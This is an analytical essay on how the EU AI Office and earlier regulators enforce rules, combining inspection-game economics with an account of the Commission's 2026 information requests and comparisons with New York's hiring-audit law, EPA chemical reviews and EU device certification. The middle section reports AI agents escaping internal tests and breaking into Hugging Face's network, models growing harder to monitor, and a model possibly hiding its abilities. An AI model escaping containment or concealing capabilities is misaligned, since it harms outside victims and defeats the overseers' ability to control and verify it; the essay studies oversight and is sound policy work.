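Pollution control provides better evidence about companies. *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviews studies, mostly of American regulators, and finds that inspections and penalties substantially reduce later violations, both at the company concerned and at other companies' plants, and also reduce emissions. However, a factory inspector can send a sample from the pipe to a laboratory. The findings are therefore good evidence that enforcement works when inspectors can recognise a breach, but much weaker evidence about rules for which nobody has a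 reliable test.

### When the regulator reacts

Becker's formula assumes that the chance of inspection, like the chance of rain, doesn't depend on how people behave. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, calls this the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint. Police, for example, respond to how many people speed.

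Tsebelis models speeding as an inspection game, in which the police and drivers each choose their best response to the other. If the police always patrol, nobody speeds. The police then stop patrolling, because patrols cost money and catch nobody, and drivers start speeding again. The outcome is stable only when both sides randomise, with some drivers speeding and the police patrolling some of the time.

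The same game fits an AI regulator. Let K be the cost of an inspection and B the value to the regulator of finding a breach. In equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, which gives:

share of companies that break the rule = K ÷ (d × B)

chance of inspection = c ÷ (d × F)

Suppose an inspection costs €1 million, finding a breach is worth €10 million to the regulator, and d, the chance that an inspection detects a breach, is 50%. Then 20% of companies break the rule and the regulator inspects 10% of all companies. If the legislature doubles the fine, the regulator inspects only 5%, but 20% of companies still break the rule because the fine doesn't appear in the first equation. Halving the cost of an inspection or doubling d would cut the share of companies breaking the rule to 10%.

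In Tsebelis's model, increasing the rewards for obeying the law also leaves the violation rate unchanged, because the police respond by enforcing less.

Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, shows that if an inspection costs the agency more than it gains from finding even the worst breach, the agency never inspects and the firm spends nothing on compliance, whatever the fine. Franckx assumes that inspections always find the breach, and weak detection makes this outcome more likely. With d at 5% in our example, an inspection would cost the regulator €1 million and be worth at most €500,000, so a regulator that reasoned this way would never inspect.

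Franckx reports that Hirshleifer and Rasmusen disputed Tsebelis's conclusion that larger fines do not reduce crime. They argued that this conclusion depends on the police and the public choosing at the same time. If the police can announce a policy first and stick to it, even when patrolling no longer seems worthwhile, they said, larger penalties do reduce crime. In Franckx's own model, small changes to the fines do not affect the firm's behaviour, but large ones can.

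### Making a threat believable

Economists call a threat or promise credible when the people it concerns expect someone to carry it out. A regulator gains by announcing that it will inspect, because companies then comply. But once they comply, each inspection costs money and finds no violations, so a regulator that decides each year whether to inspect will be tempted not to. Companies can foresee this, so they may never believe the announcement.

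The usual solution is for the regulator to announce an inspection strategy and commit to it, which Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call leadership. A legal duty to evaluate a random selection of models each year would commit the regulator, as would a budget it could spend only on these evaluations. The AI Act contains no such duty, so companies can bet that the AI Office won't evaluate any models.

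A committed schedule doesn't have to cover every period. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) works out the best schedule for an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods and faces an opponent who can count them. Suppose the inspector has one visit to use over four quarters, and a company caught breaking the rules loses as much as it would have gained by getting away with it. Under the paper's formula, the inspector visits in the first quarter with a probability of one in five. If the visit is still unused, the probability rises to one in four in the second quarter, one in three in the third, and certainty in the fourth.

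If the inspector commits to this schedule, the company obeys the rules until the visit takes place. It then knows that nobody else is coming and breaks the rules for the rest of the year. A regulator that can manage nine evaluations a year should therefore avoid using all nine by the summer, or at least keep companies from finding out that it has. The model assumes that an inspection always catches a breach in progress, so it doesn't apply to a regulator with poor detection.

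### What companies learn from a quiet year

Companies have to guess how strictly a regulator will enforce a new law, and they revise the guess as they see what it does. If five providers think their regulator is equally likely to be active, with a 50% chance of inspecting each of them every year, or passive, inspecting nobody, they can learn a lot from one year. An active regulator would have only a 1 in 32 chance of inspecting none of the five that year. So if the providers tell each other whether they were inspected, and none was, they will put the chance that the regulator is active at about 3%.

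A provider that knows only about its own inspections learns more slowly. Its estimate falls from 50% to 33% after one year without an inspection and to 20% after two.

Suppose the active regulator has a 20% chance of detecting a violation, so that its expected fine for our imaginary company is €60 million. If the company thinks there is a 50% chance that it faces such a regulator, it expects to pay €30 million, which is just enough to make it comply. After a year without an inspection, its estimate drops to €20 million, or to less than €2 million if it has heard that no other company was inspected either. In both cases it stops complying, even though the law and the fine haven't changed.

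A single visible inspection would reverse firms' growing belief that the regulator is passive, because a passive regulator never inspects anyone. This fits Gray and Shimshack's finding that enforcement against one polluter improves behaviour at other plants, which can only happen if the operators of those plants hear about it. Keeping inspections secret means firms take longer to recognise a passive regulator, but it also removes much of an active regulator's effect on their behaviour.

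A Lawfare article argued in May 2026, before the AI Office had its powers, that asking every signatory of the Code of Practice to show how it was meeting its commitments would set a baseline for supervision. Waiting for something to go wrong, it argued, would suggest that the Office only reacts. Written requests take little enough work that the Office can send them to every signatory, which raises the chance of being checked to 100%. But if the company writes the answers, they do little to raise the chance that a check finds a breach.

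Lawfare cites the Digital Services Act as a precedent. The European Commission opened proceedings under it against X within months, and then against TikTok, Meta and others. According to Lawfare, platforms that might have treated the law as a formality changed their approach even without early fines. If so, a regulator can establish credibility before it punishes anyone. However, Lawfare doesn't measure the change, and the platforms were dealing with officials who already had years of experience with competition cases.

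### Obeying the part that officials can see

Some duties are much easier to check than others, which a single value of d does not show. Suppose our company spends €2 million on writing the required documents and €28 million on the testing and security work they describe. Suppose also that d is 90% for the paperwork, because an inspector will almost certainly notice a missing document, and 3% for the work behind it. With half the providers inspected, the expected fine is €270 million for skipping the paperwork and €9 million for skipping the work. A company that weighs only money will write the documents but do little of the work, because skipping the work saves more than the expected fine.

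A rule that officials can only partly check does change behaviour, but mostly the behaviour they can check. Lawfare warned of a framework that produces paperwork to satisfy a legal requirement but no useful safety information. Such a system might look successful in the regulator's files because every report would be complete and on time.

Penalties can even discourage companies from looking for problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that if a law applies only to models with dangerous properties, developers have an incentive not to investigate whether theirs have any. A duty to reduce risks creates the same incentive, because thorough testing produces evidence that an inspector could use against the company. To counter this, the law has to treat a missing or weak test as a breach in itself, and officials have to be able to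 recognise a weak test.

### When the public takes the law as proof

The law also affects people who never deal with the regulator. It can give them false assurance, which leads them to stop taking their own precautions. Suppose a bank's own tests would catch 30% of the dangerous faults in a model before the bank used it. The bank hears that the EU now supervises frontier AI and drops its tests as redundant. If official checks catch only 2.5% of those faults, the bank is less safe than it was before the law.

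The evidence that unchecked AI rules lead buyers to skip their own tests is indirect. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief described the EU's power to check frontier models as if the checks were already taking place. If specialists in verification can make that mistake, a bank's purchasing department probably can too. But this shows only that people misread the law, and some of them may still run their own tests.

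The regulator could limit the damage by publishing which models it has evaluated, for which dangers, and when, though the EU's rules don't require it to. But publishing immediately would show companies when the regulator had used up its inspections for the year, so it might be better to wait until the year ends.

### Law first or capacity first

Few of the critics quoted so far want governments to delay legislation. Still, the findings of Reuel, Soder and colleagues and of Seth and Sankarapu support a case for building regulators' capacity first, because an early law may falsely reassure the public, reward good paperwork, make the regulator dependent on the companies, and cause the regulator to lose its authority at the first failure.

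The argument about dependence is the weakest of these, because waiting to pass a law wouldn't end the dependence. Von Knebel is right that short-staffed regulators come to rely on the companies they oversee. But Ball and Ramakrishnan expect society to keep relying on developers for information about their models for the foreseeable future, even with robust regulation and far more independent testing, which they concede "may be disturbing". Until there is a law, the company also decides what to share. For example, METR needed OpenAI's approval before it could publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

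The loss of authority is a more serious risk. If the AI Office evaluated a model, raised no concerns, and the model then caused serious harm that the evaluation should have predicted, companies would learn that d was low, and more inspections of the same kind wouldn't change their minds. A regulator can reduce this risk by starting with duties it knows how to check, since a fine for withholding documents doesn't depend on the science of evaluation.

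Regulators' funding seems to depend more on what politicians want at the time than on what the statute says. Those who want the law first argue that a mandate brings money and staff. The AI Office does have more people than it had before the duties took effect, and the Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement. But the UK AI Security Institute grew faster and larger without any power to compel companies. A mandate doesn't protect a budget either. *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance* (Alm and Shimshack, 2014) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed substantial cuts to its inspections after decades of enforcing federal law.

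The argument from access is better. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's view, the main task of regulation at present is arguably to help the public and policymakers understand the risks. Regulators can't learn much about models they aren't allowed to examine. The UK institute has learned a great deal through voluntary access, so a legal right to access isn't always necessary. It matters most when a company refuses, and a company with something to hide has the strongest reason to refuse. Because expertise is scarce, Ball and Ramakrishnan would limit the law to a few large developers rather than delay it, for example by covering only those that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

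Records and whistleblowers are probably the best reason to legislate early, because they raise the chance of detection without many inspectors. Suppose our company skips a test once and saves €30 million. If the law requires it to keep its test logs for five years, and an inspector has an independent 2.5% chance of finding the gap each year, the total chance of detection is about 12%. The expected fine then rises from €15 million to €71 million, which is more than the company saved. The company could forge its logs, but that would involve more people, each of whom could report it.

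Whistleblowers can make a difference even if they seldom come forward. In the original example, where p × d was 2.5%, an additional 2.6% chance that an employee reports the breach would raise the total to 5%, assuming the regulator can prove what the employee reports. A report of a missing test gives officials something to look for, but if an employee suspects that a model is hiding its abilities, officials still face the scientific problem of finding out whether it is.

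Finally, some companies comply for reasons other than fines. Alm and Shimshack (2014) concluded that deterrence can't fully explain how polluters behave, and that regulators need other tools alongside it, although Shimshack wrote the same year, in *The Economics of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, that without monitoring and enforcement, environmental laws are "largely nonbinding guidance". Becker allowed for these other reasons with his catch-all term, which includes law-abidingness.

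A scandal that cost our company €600 million in lost business would double the penalty, but the public has to find out first, so reputation does little where detection is close to zero. A sense of duty doesn't depend on anyone finding out. Most large providers signed the EU's voluntary Code, which suggests that some combination of duty, reputation and convenience influences them, although signatories can also expect more trust and fewer requests for information from the Commission. A law without inspectors would probably still influence companies that already want to behave well, by defining good behaviour. It would have much less effect on companies willing to cheat, and officials who relied on goodwill could not identify them.

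## The European Commission's first four months of enforcement

By early December 2026, AI companies had had four months to see how actively the European Commission's AI Office would use its new powers. The Commission had sent formal questions to more than 30 of them, and a second set to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests. It had not announced any evaluations, orders or fines.

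### Questions to more than 30 companies

When the powers took effect on 2 August, the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) found it difficult to predict how the AI Office would use them, though the Office had said its informal dialogues with providers would continue and might intensify. On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about their Article 55 duties, such as testing and incident reporting. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes supervision before August as very cooperative and takes the requests as a sign that the Office now expects providers to have their documents ready.

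On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had sent information requests about safety and security and about copyright to more than 30 companies (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). The companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen later said that about 20 companies had received the copyright questions and about 10 the safety questions (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*).

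Virkkunen said in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Informal dialogue saves work for a small office, but a company's statements there probably carry less legal weight, since the Act's fine for misleading answers applies to formal requests.

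On 9 October, Virkkunen described the safety questions to the scientific panel, which the European Commission had called to a special meeting on loss of control and how well people can monitor new models. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the questions covered testing by outside evaluators, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

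The Commission sent the companies guidance on outside testing along with the requests, and Virkkunen has called such testing an obligation under the AI Act. But Article 55 requires adversarial testing without saying outsiders must do it. The expectation that companies use independent evaluators comes from the voluntary Code of Practice, so a company that hasn't signed the Code could dispute that expectation.

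Several providers had answered by early October, though the Commission did not say which. All of them had answered by 9 November, and officials were analysing the replies.

### When the questions about escaped agents went out

News reports give different dates for the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people, dates the questions to October. Constantin relays a Euronews report of 14 October that the AI Office had sent requests to both companies after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. But Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that the questions had gone out the previous Friday, 6 November. Both Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* and ECO's *Bruxelas volta a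 questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* carry her account.

The Commission most likely sent its specific questions on 6 November. Virkkunen, who is responsible for the AI Office, was speaking three days later. The requests Euronews described in October appear to be the August ones, since they cover the same three topics. Virkkunen first named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients on 9 October, in an interview reported in dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), and this may have made the August requests look new. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports two requests to each company, which fits one in August and one in November. Officials may also have approached the companies informally in October, in which case Bloomberg's account would be right too.

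By KultureGeek's account, the Commission received the replies on 24 November.

### What the Commission knew about the incidents

In the second request, nearly four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been. It also asked which incidents had affected Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices. Another question concerned reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

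OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the main incidents before making them public, officials said on 31 July, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Virkkunen confirmed in Lisbon that both had filed reports, but said that the Commission lacked a full picture and sometimes learned of incidents from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing. She was referring to more than these two companies; in October she had also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

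A fine can discourage a company from concealing an incident, but it can't make the company report one it hasn't noticed. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs, apparently because of OpenAI's disclosure, and found three incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. If each incident took place in a single run, an official who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any, and would have had to read about 29,000 for an even chance. Software could search the logs for outside connections much faster, but the official would need the complete logs.

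Some of the evidence may be held outside the AI company. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic's models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration at Irregular, the company that ran the tests with Anthropic. The Commission can send an Article 91 request to Anthropic, but not to a contractor. Outside testing, which the Commission is encouraging, therefore adds to the places where a model can escape and where the records might be.

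Officials can check a company's answers to some of the questions against outside evidence, but they would need access to the company's records or systems to check others.

| Question | Evidence from outside the company | Evidence from inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| How many incidents were there? | Press reports, complaints, victims' records | A search of the complete test logs |
| Which affected Europe? | European victims who noticed an intrusion | The addresses that agents contacted |
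| Which models caused them? | Very little, since victims see traffic rather than the model behind it | Records of each run |
| Are the test environments secure? | Published investigations of past escapes | An attempt to break out |
| Do outside experts test the models? | The evaluators' own reports | Contracts, and the access the evaluators received |

The Hugging Face attack is the easiest case to check because the victim kept its own records. Hardwareluxx reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, so officials could look for gaps in OpenAI's account. If no victim notices an incident, officials have no similar record to check. To test a company's containment, they would probably have to rely on their right to evaluate models. The company might object that this right covers infrastructure for hosting a model rather than for testing it.

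### Months of negotiation over Mythos

The Commission had trouble getting access to Anthropic's Mythos well before August. Earlier in the year, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI had offered access to its technology unprompted, but that talks with Anthropic were not far enough along for him to speculate about access, KFGO reported. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could test the model only after months of negotiation, according to an October AFP report in La Gazette France.

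The American government's consent mattered as well as Anthropic's, because it had severely restricted the model's distribution outside the United States. AFP does not say how much of the delay came from Washington and how much from Anthropic. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that the United States had recently dropped restrictions when a European Parliament committee questioned Anthropic on 14 July about American control over frontier models. A European official who asked AFP for anonymity thought the same situation could happen again.

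According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen told Parliament in June that from August, companies would have to give access to their models where necessary. That requirement would help with a reluctant company, but much less with a foreign government. If American law forbade a provider to share a model, the provider would have to break either American or European law, and the Commission could fine it and still not see the model. If American restrictions kept a model off the European market, the Act might not apply to it.

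The EU could therefore find it hardest to examine a model when the American government considers it most dangerous. Keeping the model out of Europe would give some protection, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't on sale anywhere as a hacking service, and they reached another company's network over the internet.

### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test. According to Constantin, lawyers who spoke to Euronews think the Act doesn't cover internal tests.

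Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, also think that the Act leaves out development and testing. They called on lawmakers to close what they see as a loophole that exposes people and companies in Europe to dangerous experiments. They also regretted that the EU had dropped plans to make AI companies liable for the damage they cause. Liability would have given victims a remedy that did not depend on the AI Office.

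The Commission disagrees with them about the law. One of its officials said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Regnier told AFP much the same. According to Punto Informatico, this broad interpretation could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

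The Commission's interpretation would let it act only after an escape. The interpretation would also make an exemption for certain activities depend on their consequences, and a court might question whether the Act supports that.

Article 55 provides a better argument, because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from developing their models. People familiar with the planned proceedings told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The company would then be in breach for assessing the risks poorly, whether or not the Act covers the test itself. This argument would also justify asking about containment before anything escapes, as the Commission did in August.

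If the model in the test had never been on sale, OpenAI could argue that it was not yet subject to Article 55. If customers were already using the model, OpenAI would find it much harder to rely on an exemption for work before release. The Commission might also argue that an agent loose on the internet is operating in real-world conditions, even if nobody intended it to. OpenAI could also point out that its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before the Commission could fine anyone, although the duties had applied since August 2025.

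If the lawyers are right, the EU has failed to check test environments because it lacks the authority to do so. Hiring more evaluators wouldn't fix that, and lawmakers would have to change the Act.

### Sixteen member states without a settled authority

Each member state had until August 2025 to appoint a national authority under the Act. In November 2026, 16 of the 27 had still not formally done so, according to a Politico report carried by Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026). Ten of the 16 had made provisional decisions that needed formal approval. The other six, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia, had not chosen an authority. The Commission confirmed the figures, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked it to start proceedings against the governments concerned.

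The delay matters less for frontier models, because only the AI Office supervises their providers. But national authorities would be an obvious place for a local company to report an attack by an escaped AI agent. In November the Commission had to ask two American companies which incidents had affected Europe. Working authorities in every member state might have provided some of that information.

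Estonia is presumably one of the ten with provisional decisions. Its justice and digital minister, Liisa Pakosta, blamed the delay partly on the EU's changes to its AI legislation, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. She would prefer a central European authority to do the supervising. That might suit a small country with few specialists, but it would give more work to the AI Office, which is already short of them.

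### Two readings of a quiet autumn

The Commission says the Act is working as planned. As evidence, it told AFP that several providers had already complied with its requests. Regnier said that people could feel safe in Europe because the EU had put guardrails in place. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the first actions are always information requests and that investigations can follow.

It makes sense for an office that can do only a few evaluations a year to start with written questions, because the answers may show where to look. Article 92 also requires this order for compliance checks. But every company replying doesn't show that any of the replies were true.

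In November, three groups that work on AI policy and safety, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to EU leaders with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they wrote that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify these, for example on computing power and evaluation results. They also asked the Commission to follow its requests with its other powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

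The signatories doubt whether the Commission can go beyond requests, though they don't object to its having started with them. Some of Virkkunen's statements support their doubt. She told TVN24 that models have become so advanced that they are increasingly difficult to evaluate, and that evaluating them takes talent, expertise and enough time. Benifei believes the Act anticipated incidents like those of the summer, but he told AFP that he worried about the AI Office's capacity to enforce it.

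### What would tell the two readings apart

Three events would be informative, and none had publicly occurred by early December.

| Event | What it would show |
|---|---|
| A first evaluation under Article 92 | The AI Office has people and a method that it is prepared to rely on |
| A finding that contradicts a provider's answer | It can detect a false or incomplete claim |
| A binding measure or a fine | It is willing to act on what it knows |

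A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. This rules out an evaluation of either company over the incidents. The Commission doesn't have to publish its evaluations, though, so it could have started one elsewhere without telling the public.

Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. Even a large fine would be weak evidence of the AI Office's ability to verify compliance, because the companies disclosed the incidents themselves and the Commission could build much of its case from their reports. The Commission would learn more, and better demonstrate that ability, by finding an incident that a company had not disclosed.

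The lack of an evaluation in the first four months is weak evidence for either side, because an office working through its powers in order and one that didn't know what to do next would both have sent requests and read the answers. It should become clearer which description fits during 2027, when the Commission has to decide whether to accept the answers or test them.

By then, American pressure will make it harder to interpret a lack of fines. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and the official who spoke to AFP acknowledged how much the EU depends on American technology. If the Commission never fines OpenAI or Anthropic, it may have lacked proof or feared retaliation. An evaluation is less provocative than a fine because the Commission can carry one out without accusing anybody. If it still carries out no evaluations, that would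 more strongly suggest a lack of capacity. Members of the European Parliament could ask for the number of evaluations each year, as one member asked for staff numbers in June.

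## Earlier regulators that took on more than they could check

The AI Office's four-month record is too short to judge it by. Other regulators took on comparable duties years ago, and auditors have since counted how much of the work they did. New York City's law on hiring software is the case closest in subject to AI oversight.

### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or screens job applicants. The city enacted it in December 2021, and the rules took effect on 5 July 2023, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023). An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software.

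The audit required by Local Law 144 is mostly arithmetic. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of software that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate divided by the men's, called the impact ratio, is 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

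The department that enforces the law mostly protects consumers and workers. Its commissioner told the City Council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to gain that expertise (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The city's technology office advised the department on the rules.

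The New York State Comptroller audited the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law. The department responsible had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one breach. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential breaches, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). If all 17 are real, the department found about 6% of the breaches. Nobody has ruled on them, so the share could be higher if some aren't breaches, or lower if the Comptroller's staff missed others.

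Both teams read public documents, so a lack of access can't explain the difference. The department had a formal workbook for these reviews but didn't use it. It also didn't consistently use its arrangement with the technology office for expert help, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

The department relied mainly on complaints to find breaches and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law (Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

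The 32 companies had at least published something. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students searched for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The law applies only if the software's score outweighs every other factor, replaces them or overrules them. The employer decides whether it does, so two employers could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or falls outside it, which is what the paper's title refers to.

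Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 of the published audits and found that many left out applicants whose sex or race was unknown. Suppose software advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84, along with 8 of 40 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 40 were women, the software advanced 50 of 140 women, and the ratio was 0.71. An auditor who correctly calculated 0.84 would have missed the larger disparity. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often make this difference.

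The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train staff, track complaints and consult the technology office. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to look for breaches that no one had reported, citing limited resources. It also declined to find out why so few people complain.

The department's funding grew under a new mayor. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), the city plans to add 71 posts to the department's 450. In September 2026 the department announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, with an initial $4 million. Its biggest result so far is a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay. None of the enforcement actions WilmerHale describes was over a bias audit.

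New York's problem is easier than the AI Office's in one important way, because anyone with the applicants' data can recalculate an impact ratio, and no similar calculation can show whether a model has hidden objectives. The AI Office's job is easier in two other ways. The AI Act's computing threshold leaves less room to argue about who is covered, and the EU has far fewer providers of frontier models than New York has employers, so the AI Office could realistically examine all of them. The New York case shows that a regulator can miss most breaches even when the method is simple and the evidence is public.

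### Chemical reviews in the United States

The AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate models, while the Toxic Substances Control Act, as amended in 2016, requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to evaluate chemicals by set deadlines.

For a chemical already on sale, the EPA has to publish the scope of its evaluation within six months and finish within three years, or three and a half with an extension. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it has another year to propose a rule. Each time it completes an evaluation, it generally has to start another.

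The EPA has 90 days to review a new chemical. Before Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, a company could start manufacturing after that period unless the EPA stopped it, and the agency made formal decisions on only about 20% of applications. Companies must now wait for a decision, so the amendment multiplied the number of decisions the EPA has to make by about five.

The EPA office that reviews chemicals barely grew between 2018 and 2022. *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, puts its staff at the equivalent of about 300 full-time employees in 2018 and 305 in 2022, when the office estimated that it needed 374. Its funding stayed roughly level for six years after the amendment. Congress had let the EPA charge companies fees to cover up to 25% of its costs, but the fees brought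 in about 13% of a cost estimate that the agency called artificially low. In June 2022 the division for new chemicals had two human health assessors, and it can't complete a review without such assessors.

| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the first ten evaluations | June 2017 | All on time |
| The first ten evaluations | June 2020 | Nine late, by two to seven months |
| Proposed rules for those ten chemicals | One year after each evaluation | One by February 2023, four months late |
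| New chemicals, 2017 to 2022 | 90 days | Typically fewer than 10% on time |

Some new chemicals waited far longer than 90 days. Of the applications that arrived in 2018, 10% were still under review in May 2022.

The EPA doesn't consider most of the new-chemical reviews late, because the companies had agreed to suspend the 90-day deadline in nearly every case. But a company that can't sell its product without the agency's approval is in a weak position to refuse. A regulator's record of meeting deadlines is therefore hard to judge without knowing who can suspend them.

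The EPA missed more than 90% of its deadlines for new chemicals, although it had 82% of the staff it said it needed. Even a small staff shortage, if it is constant, can make a regulator late with almost everything, because unfinished work accumulates. If 100 applications arrive each year and the staff can complete 82, the backlog grows by 18 a year. After about 14 months it reaches 21, which takes three months to clear, so a new application will miss a 90-day deadline before anyone opens it. After five years the wait is over a year. This is a simplified model of the EPA, which had other problems too.

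The EPA needed to redo some of the evaluations it had completed. It had assumed that workers always had protective equipment and used it properly. When it dropped that assumption, some of its conclusions changed for eight of the first ten chemicals. It had also left out some exposure through air and water, on the grounds that other laws covered it. For asbestos, a court ruled that the agency had been wrong to ignore old uses, such as material already in buildings. A larger staff would have sped up the evaluations but would not, by itself, have corrected the assumptions behind them.

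The EPA Office of Inspector General (2020), the agency's internal watchdog, had warned that a lack of staff and planning put later deadlines at risk. The EPA then analysed its workforce and set hiring targets, but these were out of date by the time GAO asked about them. It also tried to reduce its workload, and for biofuels it began combining six separate risk assessments into one report. The agency hired 26 people in the months after May 2022, but hiring can slow an office down at first because new assessors need long training from senior staff who would otherwise be reviewing chemicals.

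GAO blamed poor workforce planning as well as a lack of resources. The EPA accepted the recommendation but insisted that money was the main problem. The two explanations are hard to separate because an agency needs funding to fill posts, and it can't make a good case for that funding without knowing which posts it needs.

Progress since then has been slow. A later GAO report found that the new chemicals division still had no systematic process for managing its performance. Three of GAO's recommendations on chemicals were still open in January 2025, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. In November 2025, more than nine years after the amendment, the EPA had not completed corrective actions its Inspector General recommended in 2023, according to Mondaq's *EPA's FY 2026 Top Management Challenges Include Meeting Statutory Requirements*.

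A late review of a chemical is still correct because the substance has not changed, but a provider can change its model quickly, so a late evaluation may no longer apply. A slow EPA also keeps new chemicals off the market, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to demand a faster agency. A slow AI Office does not hold providers back in the same way, because they can sell a model in the EU without waiting for an evaluation. In this respect frontier models are more like older chemicals, which stay on sale while the EPA falls behind on its reviews.

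### Certifying medical devices in the EU

The EU adopted its Medical Device Regulation in 2017, after scandals over breast implants and other products. It requires stronger evidence that devices are safe, and manufacturers have to replace the certificates they obtained under the old rules. Private organisations called notified bodies examine all but the simplest devices and issue the certificates. They also had to qualify again before certifying devices under the new law.

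Few notified bodies had been designated under the EU's medical device regulation when the work began. *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), from Team-NB, the notified bodies' European association, gives the number designated as 18 in 2020, 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022 and 42 in 2023. The EU postponed the regulation from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic. When it took effect, Europe had at most 60% of the designated bodies it would have in 2023.

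The bodies also had less capacity than their number suggested, because each may certify only certain kinds of device. By the summer of 2025, 26% of refused applications were outside the body's scope and 39% were incomplete, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*.

By the end of February 2025, manufacturers had submitted 28,489 applications, and notified bodies had issued 12,177 certificates and rejected 650 applications, according to ECA Academy's *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*. That left about 15,700 applications, or 55%, neither certified nor rejected, though manufacturers may have withdrawn some of them. ECA Academy's later *Survey Results from Team Notified Body on the MDR and IVDR* gives 25,978 applications at the end of 2025. It covered only Team-NB's members, while the earlier survey covered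 51 bodies, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the queue had shrunk.

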